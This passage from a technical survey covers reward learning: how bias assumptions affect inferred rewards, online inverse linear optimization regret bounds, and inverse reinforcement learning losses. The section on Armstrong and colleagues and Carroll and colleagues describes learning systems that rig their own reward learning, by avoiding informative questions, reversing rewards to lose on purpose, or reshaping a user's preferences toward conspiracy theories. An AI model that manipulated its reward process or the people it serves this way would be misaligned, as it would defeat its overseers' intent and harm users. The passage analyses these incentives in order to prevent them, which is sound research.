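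### How much do the assumptions have to supply?

Shah and colleagues tested whether a few broad assumptions are enough. They simulated demonstrators in 14 × 14 gridworlds with seven rewarded squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a version that chose actions with random noise. A neural network learned to imitate the demonstrators' planning, on the assumption that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments.

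One version of the method was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks and inferred the rest. Another was given none, and its network first learned to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted to the demonstrator. The table shows the true reward obtained by planning with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum, averaged over all demonstrators.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
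|---|---|
| Plans optimally | 67.0% |
| Plans optimally but acts with random noise | 79.7% |
| Rewards known for most tasks | 89.5% |
| Close to optimal, with biases learned from behaviour | 86.4% |
| Biases learned from behaviour, with no starting point | 2.6% |

Without the near-optimal starting point, the method learned almost nothing useful about the reward, yet it predicted behaviour better. On new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 63.6% for the version that started near-optimal. So a model can predict what a person will do even when its learned reward is useless as a description of what they want, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. Predictive accuracy on held-out behaviour is therefore a poor check on a learned reward.

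Learning the biases reduced performance when the demonstrator was optimal, because the neural planner was only approximate. The version with known rewards reached 86.9% of the maximum, while an exact planner that assumed optimality reached 98.1%. But the exact planner fell to 8.7% when the demonstrator was optimal except for random noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that methods will need some knowledge of actual human biases for the foreseeable future. Their demonstrators were simulated, which made it possible to score the inferred rewards.

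A biased person's behaviour can reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their path doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell from their path which one they prefer.

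### When the system's actions change what it learns

So far the evidence about the reward has been fixed before the system acts. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn a reward and pursue it at the same time. A learning process, in their definition, gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The value of a policy π is then

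V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

The system scores a history with the reward it learned from that history. This is self-scoring again, except that the system's actions can now influence which reward it learns.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to finding out a fact about the environment. Formally, each possible environment μ has fixed probabilities P(R | μ), and the system's beliefs about the reward follow from its beliefs about which environment it is in:

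P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the system expects to end up with is the same for every policy, and *riggable* otherwise. Being unriggable is a weaker condition than being uninfluenceable, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their reward function. The banker reward is easier to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor reward yields 1. What kind of learning this is depends on what the parents might say:

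- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. It is still influenceable, since the choice of parent decides the career whenever the two disagree.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent, and a child who maximizes V asks the mother.

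Riggable learning can lead to a choice that is worse than an alternative under every candidate reward. Suppose asking the mother lowers both rewards by 1. Asking her then yields 9 under the banker reward and 0 under the doctor reward, while asking the father yields 10 and 1. Asking the father is better under either reward. But a child who asks him is scored as a doctor and gets 1, while a child who asks the mother is scored as a banker and gets 9, so a child who wants the higher score asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this never happens when the learning process is unriggable.

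An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, the program can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the average reward function doesn't change. The program will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

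A small gridworld shows how these incentives affect behaviour. Money to the north is worth 10 under the banker reward, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 under the doctor reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, its reward is an even mix of the two. The mother's answer counts as correct. The table gives the value of the policy each agent learns.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own learned reward | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
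|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking and takes the money. It already knows from training what they would say, but the answer only counts if the agent hears it. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is closer, and half the time his answer differs from the mother's.

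The counterfactual agent pursues the reward it *would* have learned by following a fixed default policy, in this case walking straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. A system that must maximize whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. But it gains nothing by writing a new message if it must maximize the reward the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on. The method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but designers have to specify a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want this protection have to give up later corrections.

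A system that learns dynamics while in use also affects its own data. But driving down one road doesn't change past travel times on another, and choosing observations that make a route look faster doesn't shorten the trip.

The counterfactual method needs some fact about the reward that the system can't influence, such as what the mother would have said. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider people whose wants change in response to the system. In their example, Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's wants at that moment, the highest-scoring policy over more than two steps is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories. Scoring every step by Bob's initial wants avoids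 this, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which of a person's wants should count. Each either encourages influence that people would object to or is so cautious that, in many settings, doing nothing is the only option that counts as optimal. They also find that the influence can look desirable when the same numbers are used to describe a different situation, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right choice. For a person like Bob, the decision loss isn't well defined until someone decides which of his reward functions to use as R.

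## Can expert demonstrations stand in for the true reward?

A person's choices are evidence about the true reward if their wants stay fixed and they are good at satisfying them. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, give the example of a medical resident who learns from an experienced physician. For each patient, the physician chooses among several treatments by weighing effectiveness against side effects and recovery time against cost. The resident proposes a treatment and then sees the physician's choice, but never sees the physician's weights, the value of any treatment, or how much worse the proposal was.

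The resident's proposals should score well under the physician's own weights. The resident can't compute how far they fall short, because this shortfall is a decision regret under a true reward that the resident doesn't observe. But a short argument gives an upper bound on its total over all patients.

### The learning problem

Researchers call the formal version of this problem *online inverse linear optimization*. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced it in 2017. Each action is a vector x of n known attributes, and its value is the inner product ⟨c*, x⟩, where c* is a fixed vector of weights. This true objective plays the part of the true reward. In round t:

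1. The learner holds an estimate ĉₜ of the weights, the learned objective.
2. A set of feasible actions appears, and the learner recommends the action x̂ₜ that has the highest value under ĉₜ.
3. The learner sees the expert's action xₜ, which has the highest value under c*, and updates the estimate.

The feasible set can change from round to round, and most of the theorems let an adversary choose it. In the three-plan example, the attributes are speed and safety, and c* = (0.3, 0.7). Policies also fit this form because return is linear in the reward, with occupancies as the attributes and rewards as the weights. The expert's action is then a whole occupancy, which a few recorded trajectories only approximate.

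### Two losses and their sum

One can judge the learner's action by the true objective or the expert's action by the learned objective:

decision regret = ⟨c*, xₜ − x̂ₜ⟩

suboptimality loss = ⟨ĉₜ, x̂ₜ − xₜ⟩

The suboptimality loss is how far the expert's action falls short of the best one under the learned objective. The learner can compute it from ĉₜ and the two actions. The suboptimality loss can be positive, unlike the loss of a reward that scores only its own decisions, because the expert's action comes from outside the learner.

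Since ⟨c*, xₜ − x̂ₜ⟩ = −⟨c*, x̂ₜ − xₜ⟩, adding the two losses gives

decision regret + suboptimality loss = ⟨ĉₜ − c*, x̂ₜ − xₜ⟩

So the sum is the error in the objective multiplied by the difference between the actions. Neither loss can be negative, because xₜ is the best action under c* and x̂ₜ is the best under ĉₜ.

In the three-plan example, the person demonstrates plan B, which scores (0, 1). A learner with an estimate of 0.7 has ĉ = (0.7, 0.3) and recommends plan A, which scores (1, 0). Under the learned weights, B is worth 0.3 and A is worth 0.7, so the suboptimality loss is 0.4. Under the true weights the values are reversed, so the regret is also 0.4. The error in the objective is (0.4, −0.4) and the difference between the actions is (1, −1). Their inner product is 0.8, as the identity requires. Other estimates give:

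| Estimate of p | Plan recommended | Suboptimality loss | Decision regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.41 | C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

When the estimate is 0.41, the suboptimality loss is only a tenth of the regret. Kitaoka (2026) notes in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* that bounding either loss does not bound the other. A small suboptimality loss in one round therefore does not show that the recommendation was good.

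### How to bound a regret that nobody can see

The table also shows that the suboptimality loss rises steadily from 0.41 to 0.5, while the regret stays at 0.1. The suboptimality loss therefore has the slope that decision regret lacks. It is convex in ĉ, and one of its subgradients (a subgradient is a slope for functions with kinks) is gₜ = x̂ₜ − xₜ, the difference between two actions that the learner has seen. Online gradient descent takes a step of size η against it:

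ĉₜ₊₁ = ĉₜ − η gₜ

If the new estimate falls outside the set of allowed objectives, the learner moves it to the nearest allowed one. Expanding the square shows how the distance to the true objective changes:

‖ĉₜ₊₁ − c*‖² ≤ ‖ĉₜ − c*‖² − 2η ⟨ĉₜ − c*, gₜ⟩ + η² ‖gₜ‖²

The inner product in the middle is the sum of the two losses. So if a recommendation has a large regret and η is small, the update moves the estimate closer to c*, even though the learner doesn't know where c* is. The distance can't fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Let D be the largest distance between two allowed objectives and K the largest distance between two feasible actions. Adding up T rounds gives

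total of both losses ≤ D²/(2η) + ηK²T/2

With η = D/(K√T), the right-hand side is DK√T. The suboptimality losses are never negative, so the total regret alone is at most DK√T. The average regret is then at most DK/√T, or 1% of DK after 10,000 rounds. The true objective appears in the proof, but the algorithm never uses it.

In the three-plan example, the learner matches the person's choice after three updates. The weights start at (0.7, 0.3), with η = 0.15, and the same three plans come up every round. The learner recommends A, sees the person choose B, and moves to (0.55, 0.45). It then recommends C, which scores (0.6, 0.6), and moves to (0.46, 0.51). It recommends C again and moves to (0.37, 0.57), which makes B the best plan. The total regret is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The final weights correspond to p ≈ 0.39, not the true 0.3, and they stay there because the learner now recommends the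 plan the person chooses.

### The all-zero objective

If every weight in ĉ is zero, all actions look equally good, so the suboptimality loss is zero whatever the expert does. Sakaue (2026) points out in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* that a learner can make the loss as small as it likes by scaling its weights down, which doesn't change any recommendation. The expert's choices reveal only the direction of c*, not its length. Bärmann and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring non-negative weights that sum to one, as p and 1 − p do.

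Online gradient descent doesn't get stuck at zero, because it moves whenever its recommendation differs from the expert's action, but a method that minimizes the average loss on a fixed set of demonstrations can end up there. Li, Wu and Mao (2025) study this offline setting with noisy demonstrations in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, and note that nobody knows whether minimizing the suboptimality loss also keeps the learner's decisions close to the right ones.

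Li and colleagues instead subtract a small penalty, such as a multiple of ‖x‖², from the value of every action before computing the loss. This makes the best action unique and lets it change smoothly with the weights. Zero weights favour the action with the smallest penalty, so they no longer fit every demonstration perfectly. Li and colleagues prove that the new loss bounds the average squared distance between the actions chosen under the estimated and true objectives, which in turn bounds the regret. They assume that the noise in the demonstrations averages to zero.

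### From √T to log T

A total of order √T still grows without limit. The learner can do better because an expert's best action contains more information than an arbitrary gradient. Whenever the learner errs, the expert's action xₜ scores at least as high as the learner's action x̂ₜ under the true objective, but no higher under the learned one. The two objectives therefore lie on opposite sides of a plane, and the learner can discard every candidate on the learned objective's side.

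*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) shows how much regret the remaining uncertainty can cause. Suppose two candidate objectives lie at an angle α on either side of a central direction, and the difference between two actions is perpendicular to that direction. Whichever action the learner picks, it is worse than the other action by sin α under one of the candidates, or about 0.17 for an angle of 10 degrees. The paper's method guesses the centre of the region of remaining candidates so that the region shrinks quickly, which gives a total regret of order n⁴ log T. Gollapudi and colleagues used a different centre in 2021 and reduced this to order n log T.

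Both methods have to store a list of constraints that grows with every round. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that Gollapudi and colleagues' method takes at least on the order of n⁵T³ operations per round. Their own method achieves a regret bound of order n log T with the online Newton step, a form of gradient descent that adjusts its step in each direction based on past gradients. The computation per round doesn't grow with T.

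Let rₜ be the sum of the two losses in round t, and R its total. The online Newton step guarantees, up to a constant factor in front of n log T, that

R ≤ (n log T)/η + η Σ rₜ²

If the expert always chooses the best action, rₜ lies between 0 and some bound B, so rₜ² ≤ B·rₜ. With η = 1/(5B), the last term is at most R/5. Subtracting R/5 from both sides shows that R is at most of order Bn log T. Small losses have even smaller squares, so the guarantee tightens as the learner improves.

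Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues also show that no learner can avoid regret of order n. In their construction, the feasible actions in each of the first n rounds differ only in one attribute that has not come up before, whose true weight is positive or negative with equal probability. The learner can only guess, so it loses B/4 per round on average. The bound depends on the scale of the problem, because the actions in this construction get longer as n grows. Cai and colleagues explain that if c* and all actions have length at most 1, the same construction gives a bound of order √n.

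### Bounds that do not grow with time

If the bound does not depend on T, the resident's total shortfall stays finite even over an endless career. Gollapudi and colleagues gave such a bound in 2021, but it was exponential in n log n. Later work improved on it by restricting the decisions.

Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, assume that in every round, each alternative is worse than the expert's action by at least Δ times its distance from that action. This gap rules out near-ties, and halving Δ makes the bound four times as large.

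Kitaoka assumes that the attributes are integers in a limited range and that the best action is always unique. These conditions guarantee that some objective, not necessarily the true one, scores the expert's action higher than every alternative by at least a fixed margin. The number of mistakes is then finite.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) assumes M-convex action sets, in which one can turn any action into any other through a series of feasible swaps, as when choosing five items from a list. If an expert picks item i when they could have swapped it for item j, then i has the higher weight. With n items there are only about n²/2 pairs to rank, so even a simple algorithm makes at most order n² mistakes. A refined algorithm lowers the regret to order n log n.

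*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) removed all such restrictions and obtained a regret of order n. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rewards at several levels of precision and recommends the action with the most weighted votes. The number of candidates is exponential in n. When the expert's choice becomes known, the algorithm deletes the candidates that gave that choice a poor score and doubles the weight of those that correctly scored it above the recommended action. The winning action need not be optimal for any single objective, so the method recommends actions without producing a learned reward.

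Cai and colleagues reached the same order a month later with a fast algorithm that keeps a single estimate of the objective. An AI system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt. Like the online Newton step, the algorithm keeps a matrix H that records how much it has learned in each direction, and it takes longer steps in directions it has explored less. Earlier proofs used the logarithm of the determinant of H, which grows with log T. The new proof uses the trace of H^(−1/2), which starts at n and can only fall, so the total squared step length stays bounded however large T gets.

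*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then matched the lower bound of √n with a randomized method not known to run in polynomial time. In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved √n with a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm. This algorithm works like the one by Cai and colleagues, but when the estimate moves far enough in some direction, the algorithm undoes what H recorded there earlier, so it can take larger steps.

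| Source | Order of total regret | Conditions and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sakaue and colleagues | 1/Δ² | A gap of Δ in every round |
| Oki and Sakaue | n log n | M-convex action sets |
| Kitaoka | n², times factors for the range of the integers | Integer attributes, unique best action, non-negative weights that sum to one |
| Dewasurendra | n | Any action sets, but exponential cost and no learned objective |
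| Cai and colleagues | n | Any action sets, fast |
| Sakaue | √n on average | Any action sets, but no known polynomial running time and no learned objective |
| Gupta and colleagues | √n | Any action sets, polynomial time |

The constants also matter. With n = 100 and all vectors of length at most 1, one recommendation can lose at most 2. The lower bound on the total loss is 10. Gupta and colleagues guarantee a total of less than 130, while the bound of Cai and colleagues is about 2,100 and Sakaue's is about 21 million.

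### When the expert makes mistakes

All of these guarantees compare the learner with the expert. Cai and colleagues observe that their proof works as long as the expert's action in every round is at least as good as the learner's recommendation, judged by the expert's own criterion, even if it isn't the best action available. The regret then measures how far the learner falls short of the expert's actions.

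If the expert sometimes does worse than the learner, the bounds need an extra term. Let D_T be the expert's own total shortfall from the best actions, measured by c*. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues bound the learner's regret against the expert's actual choices by

n log T + √(D_T · n log T)

up to a constant factor. They explain why no useful bound against the best actions is possible in general. If the expert chooses the zero vector in every round, the choices contain no information about c*, and the learner may lose the same amount every time.

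*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, November 2026) removed the dependence on T here too. For vectors of length at most 1, the bound is of order √n + n^(1/4)·√D_T. If there are 16 attributes and the expert loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, the expert's total loss D_T is 100. Ignoring the constant factor, the learner then falls short of the expert by at most 4 + 2·10 = 24 in total, or 0.0024 per round. It falls short of the best actions by at most 124, because the expert's own loss of 100 is added. As T grows, the average gap between learner and expert disappears, but the expert's own loss of 0.01 per round remains.

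The algorithm doesn't need to know D_T, which can't be computed without the true objective. It therefore guarantees a nearly optimal learner only if the expert is nearly optimal, which has to be established in some other way.

The learner's losses may not reveal the person's mistake. If the person who overestimates plan A's safety always chooses A, a learner that settles on an estimate of 0.7 will also choose A. It then has no suboptimality loss and no regret against the person's choices, even though plan B would be better.

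Inconsistent mistakes are easier to detect. In Oki and Sakaue's setting, each choice implies that some items have higher weights than others. If the choices imply that i outranks j, j outranks k, and k outranks i, at least one was a mistake. Their algorithm restarts when it finds such a cycle, but an expert who always applies the same wrong weights never produces one. With mistakes in C rounds, the algorithm has regret of order (C + 1)·n log n and doesn't require C in advance.

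### When the expert is still learning

Experts also improve with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film recommender whose user is still learning which genres they like. The user experiences the reward of each film they watch, but the recommender observes only their choices.

One of their two models assumes only that the user's total regret after T choices, f(T), grows more slowly than T. If the same options are available every time, the recommender can copy the user's previous choice, which keeps its own total regret to at most 1 + f(T). In an environment with several states, it copies the last action the user took in the current state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

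Copying works without estimating the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that under this assumption, no method can reliably estimate the rewards. For every method, there is a user for whom the total error grows in proportion to T. A user who ends up watching only thrillers has shown that they like thrillers best, but not how much less they like comedies. When a physician sees a new patient with different treatment options each time, copying the last choice doesn't help, and the learner needs the weights.

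The other model assumes that the user chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(β·R̂(a)), where R̂ is the user's current estimate of the rewards and approaches the true one over time. Such a user never stops choosing inferior options, so a recommender can infer from the frequencies how much worse those options are. If β = 1 and the user eventually watches three thrillers for every comedy, the rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method recovers the rewards if β and the sum of all rewards are known. They conjecture that a recommender can also reach low total regret with such a user.

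The two models lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. If a user still watches an occasional comedy after years, that viewing measures how much they like comedies under the choice model with β, but may just be leftover exploration under the other model.

### Decisions and attributes outside the data

The learner in the three-plan example stopped at p ≈ 0.39 because that was close enough to choose B. If we add a plan D that scores 0.8 on speed and 0.5 on safety, the learner prefers D to B. By the true weights, D is worth 0.59 and B is worth 0.7, so the regret is 0.11. Oki and Sakaue point out that choices can't reveal parts of the objective that never affect them. In the online problem, the person would now demonstrate B and the learner would correct its estimate, but the learner can't make such corrections once the demonstrations stop. Dewasurendra shows that after m demonstrations,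 the expected regret on a new problem is of order n/m if the problem comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Problems from other distributions need a separate argument.

The guarantees also assume that someone has listed the attributes that matter. Suppose the person with p = 0.3 also values comfort, and only plan C is comfortable. They choose C over A and B, and a learner that models only speed and safety infers that p is between 0.4 and 0.6. When offered only B and D, the person chooses B, which implies that p is below 0.39. No value of p explains both choices, so any fixed estimate gets at least one of them wrong, however often the two problems come up. The theorems still hold for the value of p that fits best, but the person keeps making mistakes as judged by that value, so D_T grows in proportion to T.

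A richer class of rewards makes such contradictions less likely. Dewasurendra's bound also covers nonlinear rewards, including neural networks of limited size, for which the regret grows roughly with the number of parameters. For networks, though, the vote would involve far too many candidates to compute. Dewasurendra tested a version that describes each person's tastes by a single angle in a two-dimensional space. With film ratings from ten MovieLens users as imperfect demonstrations, this version had lower average regret than an online learner that maintains a single objective.

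## Is inverse reinforcement learning already decision-focused reward learning?

A learner that follows an expert has to run an optimizer at every step to produce its own recommendation and compare it with the expert's choice. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods work the same way. They propose a reward, plan with it, compare the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward.

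Decision-focused learning combines an optimizer inside the training loop with a loss that measures decision regret. Some methods come surprisingly close to such a loss without the true reward. The case that inverse reinforcement learning is already decision-focused reward learning starts with an inequality from 2004.

### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take highway driving as their example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps prefers the middle lane, but can hardly say how much weight each of these gets. Abbeel and Ng describe every state s by k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum ⟨c*, φ(s)⟩ whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy π are its average discounted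 feature totals:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the return of π is ⟨c*, μ(π)⟩. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations. The difference in return between the expert and the learner is then

|⟨c*, μ_E⟩ − ⟨c*, μ(π)⟩| = |⟨c*, μ_E − μ(π)⟩| ≤ ‖c*‖ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because a weight vector whose absolute values sum to at most 1 has length at most 1. The learner can estimate μ_E from demonstrations and μ(π) by running its own policy. If it brings the distance between them below ε, its return is within ε of the expert's for every reward of this form, including the true one. The learner has therefore bounded its regret relative to the expert without knowing the reward.

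The algorithm that brings the distance down works as follows:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, plan with these weights, add the resulting policy to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the policies on its list so that the average of their feature expectations is as close as possible to μ_E. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always stops and calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, their formula gives a worst-case figure of about 12,000 trajectories for 95% confidence.

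In the three-plan example, each plan's scores can serve as its feature expectations. The person demonstrates plan B, at (0, 1), and the learner starts with plan A, at (1, 0). The weights that best separate the two are (−0.71, 0.71). Plan B is the best plan for these weights, so the learner finds it in the next round and stops with no regret. But the learned weights are wrong because they penalize speed, to which the person gives a weight of 0.3. A planner using them would choose the slower of two equally safe plans.

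Abbeel and Ng point out that their guarantee comes from matching feature expectations and does not require recovering the true reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's policies.

### A game against the worst reward

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write the most widely used methods as a game between a policy π and a reward f:

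min over π of max over f of [return of the expert under f − return of π under f]

The bracket is a decision regret measured against the expert instead of the best available policy. Because the true reward is unknown, the game uses the reward that maximizes the bracket. If the class of rewards contains the true one, the learner's shortfall from the expert under the true reward is at most this maximum.

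This criterion is stronger than copying the expert's actions because it accounts for later consequences. In an example from the same paper, an agent moves through a map with three rows and earns reward in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. The learner's policy occasionally slips down a row on the second step and goes straight on every later step. If the learner copies the expert and goes straight on the first step, a slip leaves it in the bottom row for the rest of the episode. A learner that compares whole episodes goes up on the first step, which the expert never does, so a slip takes it only to the middle row.

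In the game formulation, inverse reinforcement learning trains the *policy* in a decision-focused way. The reward is used to expose differences between the learner and the expert. Once the two policies match, no reward in the class can distinguish them, so the final reward f need not resemble what the expert wants.

### Training a reward through the planner

Other methods keep the reward as their main product. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, worked on outdoor robots that convert sensor readings into a map of costs and then plan the cheapest path. Engineers usually tuned the conversion by hand, although they could easily draw the path they wanted. Maximum-margin planning learns the conversion from such paths. It looks for weights under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative, and it requires a larger margin over alternatives that differ more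 from the demonstration. Let x be the feature totals of the demonstrated path, y those of an alternative and ĉ the learned weights. The loss for one demonstration, apart from a penalty on large weights, is

max over y of [ℓ(y, x) + ⟨ĉ, y − x⟩]

Here ℓ(y, x) measures the difference between the paths, for example by counting the states on y that the demonstrator did not visit. To find the maximum, the training algorithm gives the planner a bonus for each state the demonstrator did not visit and runs it as usual. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the path the planner found. In one test, two demonstrations on the same map, one that kept to the road and one that kept out of sight, led the planner to behave differently in a region not used in training.

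Planning on a road map is fast enough to repeat for every update. In problems without a fast planner, the inner loop is itself a full reinforcement learning problem, and Swamy and colleagues prove that solving it can take a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. They reduce this to a polynomial number by starting the learner from states that the expert visited.

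### One formula for three losses

The maximum-margin loss is a structured support vector machine, or structured SVM, a standard method for predicting objects with many parts. Dalle, Baty and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Combinatorial Optimization Layers*, show that it shares a formula with SPO+ and with the Fenchel–Young losses, the family to which the penalized loss of Li and colleagues belongs. In the notation used here, the formula is

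loss = max over y of [ℓ(y) + ⟨ĉ, y − x⟩ − Ω(y) + Ω(x)]

where x is the target decision. The middle term is the advantage of y over x under the learned objective. If ℓ and Ω are zero, only this term remains, and its maximum is the suboptimality loss. The base loss ℓ adds a direct measure of how bad y is. The penalty Ω smooths the choice of y.

| Loss | Base loss ℓ(y) | Penalty Ω | What training needs |
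|---|---|---|---|
| Structured SVM | A distance between y and x | None | Target decision |
| SPO+ | Decision regret, ⟨c*, x − y⟩ | None | Target decision and true objective |
| Fenchel–Young | Zero | Yes | Target decision |

SPO+ also counts the middle term twice. Apart from that factor, it is a structured SVM whose distance is the decision regret.

The choice of base loss determines what a small training loss guarantees. Let ŷ be the best decision under ĉ. Its advantage ⟨ĉ, ŷ − x⟩ cannot be negative, so when there is no penalty, ℓ(ŷ) is at most the training loss. A small SPO+ loss therefore guarantees a small regret, and a small structured SVM loss guarantees a decision close to the target in the chosen distance. A Fenchel–Young loss has no base loss to bound, so a regret guarantee needs a further argument, such as the one Li and colleagues give.

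The next table applies the losses to the three plans. The person's true weights are (0.3, 0.7) and the target is B. The structured SVM uses a distance of 1 for any plan other than B. The Fenchel–Young loss uses entropy as its smoothing term.

| Learned weights | Plan chosen | Decision regret | Suboptimality loss | Structured SVM | SPO+ | Fenchel–Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | any | up to 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
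| (0.7, 0.3) | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.13 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| (3, 7) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The suboptimality loss is zero when all the weights are zero, but the other three losses penalize those weights. Of those three, only SPO+ is zero at the true weights. The structured SVM and Fenchel–Young losses fall further when the true weights are multiplied by ten, even though the decision stays the same, because they decrease as B's predicted lead widens and don't depend on the true size of that lead.

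### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ambiguity in the work of Abbeel and Ng. Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations, and the matching condition does not say which to prefer. Margin methods have another weakness, which appears when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than all alternatives, as often happens with imperfect demonstrators. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those that match the expert. In it, the probability of a path with feature totals y is

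P(y) = exp⟨ĉ, y⟩ / Z

where Z is the sum of exp⟨ĉ, y⟩ over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and higher rewards make a path exponentially more likely. Training maximizes the probability of the demonstrated paths, so the loss for a demonstration x is

−log P(x) = log Z − ⟨ĉ, x⟩

This is a Fenchel–Young loss. The quantity log Z is the maximum of average score plus entropy over all probability distributions on paths. The formula of Dalle and colleagues gives the same loss if y ranges over these distributions and Ω is their negative entropy. The demonstration is a single path, so its entropy is zero.

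Differentiating log Z with respect to ĉ gives the average features under P, so the gradient of the loss is

Σ P(y) · y − x

or predicted features minus demonstrated features. The suboptimality loss has almost the same gradient, with the single best decision in place of the average. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), the model gives A and B a probability of 0.32 each and C a probability of 0.36. The predicted features are (0.54, 0.54), the demonstrated ones are (0, 1), and the gradient is (0.54, −0.46). A step against it lowers the weight on speed and raises the weight on safety.

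Computing the average requires a form of planning. The algorithm works backwards from the destination to find how likely each action is in each state, then forwards from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each state. When training converges, the gradient is zero, so the predicted and demonstrated features match and Abbeel and Ng's bound applies. The bound covers the stochastic policy that the model describes. A system that plans the single best path under the learned reward follows a different policy, which may not match the expert's features.

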